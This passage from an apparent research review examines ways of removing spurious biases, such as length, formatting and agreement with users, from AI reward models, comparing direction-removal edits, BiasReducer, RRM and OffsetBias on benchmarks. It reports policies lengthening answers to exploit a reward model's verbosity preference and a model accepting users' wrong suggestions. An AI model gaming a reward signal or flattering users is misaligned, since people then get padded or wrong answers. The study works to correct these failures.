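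In the Allen Institute model, which had penalised verbosity, the edit raised accuracy on verbose correct solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%. It also raised the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.37 to 0.44, so a developer who judged repairs by that correlation would have rejected the edit. In the best-of-64 test on AlpacaEval, removing a direction moved the same model's correlation within prompts closer to zero, from −0.06 to −0.01, but the edited model's selections won only 46.2% of length-controlled comparisons with the original model's.

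Zero correlation between reward and length is therefore the wrong target when length carries information about quality, and it can be a poor measure even of whether a repair has helped. Tests with edited pairs found a reversed length bias in newer reward models, which may have come from curating data toward a similar target.

### Where one direction is not enough

Fein and colleagues tried the same approach on agreement with users. They found a direction that separated answers agreeing with the user's suggestion from answers disagreeing with it, then removed that direction. On MMLU exam questions that the Allen Institute model could otherwise answer, the edit reduced how often it accepted a user's wrong suggestion from 50.0% to 36.2%. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, the edit also reduced how often it accepted a correct suggestion, from 82.6% to 37.2%.

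The edit could not separate harmful agreement from helpful agreement because the difference is whether the user is right, which depends on the question. The researchers conclude that agreement is a more complex bias than length.

Length may look simpler partly because it was tested on grade-school mathematics. A solution with twice as many words is no more correct, so a reward model loses little there by ignoring verbosity. When someone asks for advice or an explanation, some extra words are useful and others are padding. An edit that removes verbosity would remove credit for both, just as the other edit removed credit for both kinds of agreement.

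### Choosing edits for each dataset

*BiasReducer* (September 2026) builds on this approach by preparing several edits and choosing among them for each new dataset. It first trains an encoder on controlled rewrites and natural differences between responses, so that the encoder can recognise listed attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and emojis, in a reward model's internal representation. For each attribute, it then finds the direction in the representation that varies with that attribute and adjusts the final layer along it. The size of the adjustment is the one that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference data beyond a set limit.

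For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with each one and by how much each edit would change the scores. It needs responses and their scores but no preference labels. The simpler version applies the top edit, and the fuller version combines several.

The developers compared both with further training based on RRM. The table shows average accuracy for five reward models.

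| Test | Original | RRM-based training | One edit | Several edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard subset | 52.5% | 56.7% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena votes that conflict with style | 32.8% | 37.6% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.0% | 73.9% |

RRM-based training left most of the conflict with Arena voters in place, as we would expect if off-topic ties do little to stop a model from rewarding style in relevant answers. The comparison is only a partial test of RRM, because the developers applied it to finished reward models instead of training new ones.

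A reward model that always chose the plainer answer would score 100% on the hard subset of RM-Bench, so a gain there could mean that the model depends less on style or that it has become biased toward plainer answers. The Arena test has a similar problem.

The policy-training results are more informative. With the original RM-Mistral-7B as the reward model, GRPO increased the average length of Qwen3-4B's answers from 274 words to 331. With the edited version, the average rose only to 285, and a separate AI judge rated the answers slightly higher. Llama 3.2 3B's average rose from 301 words to 318 with the original reward model and fell to 291 with the edited one, with almost no difference in judged quality.

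Both runs for each policy used the same optimiser, so the difference came from the reward model. For Qwen, editing the reward model's final layer prevented 46 of the 57 extra words. This is strong evidence that the reward model caused most of the lengthening in that experiment. Removing those words did not lower the policy's ratings, which suggests that they had added little value.

Choosing edits for each dataset worked better on average than using one fixed edit, but not on every dataset. On the hard subset of RM-Bench, the fixed edit that had done best on the original data improved accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with 6.2 for the single edit chosen for that dataset. On JudgeBiasBench, the fixed edit improved accuracy by 1.0 point and the chosen edit by 6.0.

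The choice of direction also mattered. When the developers used a different direction for each attribute, taken from the part of their network that reconstructs the representation, the average gain was at most 0.6 points on any of the three tests. Even if a network represents length simply, a developer can choose the wrong direction to remove.

BiasReducer also doesn't distinguish mistaken dependence from justified dependence. If a dataset's longer answers are better, an accurate reward model's scores will vary strongly with length, and the method may rank length as the first attribute to correct. The limit on lost accuracy offers some protection, but it applies to the data used to prepare the edits, not to the new dataset.

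### Repairs that strengthen another bias

OffsetBias, the retrained version of FsfairX, preferred bold text less than the original did but preferred lists more. To see how this can happen, suppose a reward model can't measure quality, and that quality, length and the use of lists each have a variance of one and a correlation of 0.5 with one another. The best weights for predicting quality are 0.33 for length and 0.33 for lists. If a developer retrains the model so that it can't use length, the best weight for lists rises to 0.50, because lists carry some of the information that length had provided.

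Retraining a reward model against one feature makes the model more likely to rely on another instead, unless it also gets better at judging quality. Editing a finished model avoids this shift because the other weights don't adjust, but the edit can still affect related features that share part of the same direction. Fein and colleagues likewise warn that correcting a single direction may redirect a complex bias instead of removing it.

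Correcting several features at once reduces the risk only for features that someone has listed. ODIN, FiMi-RM and calibration correct only for length. The ties in the hotel and emoji experiments depended on knowing which details to change, and BiasReducer needs its attributes specified in advance. None of them would have corrected the preference for triple spaces that an automated search found in a Skywork model, unless a developer had run such a search first.

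RRM and Crome don't need a list of spurious features, but they make other assumptions about what counts as quality. RRM labels pairs of off-topic responses as ties, which treats everything that makes one better than the other as irrelevant, including correct grammar. Crome relies on a language model to name the attributes that matter and to change them correctly. If that model lists headings and a summary as attributes of a good explanation, its improved answers will teach the reward model to prefer responses that have them.
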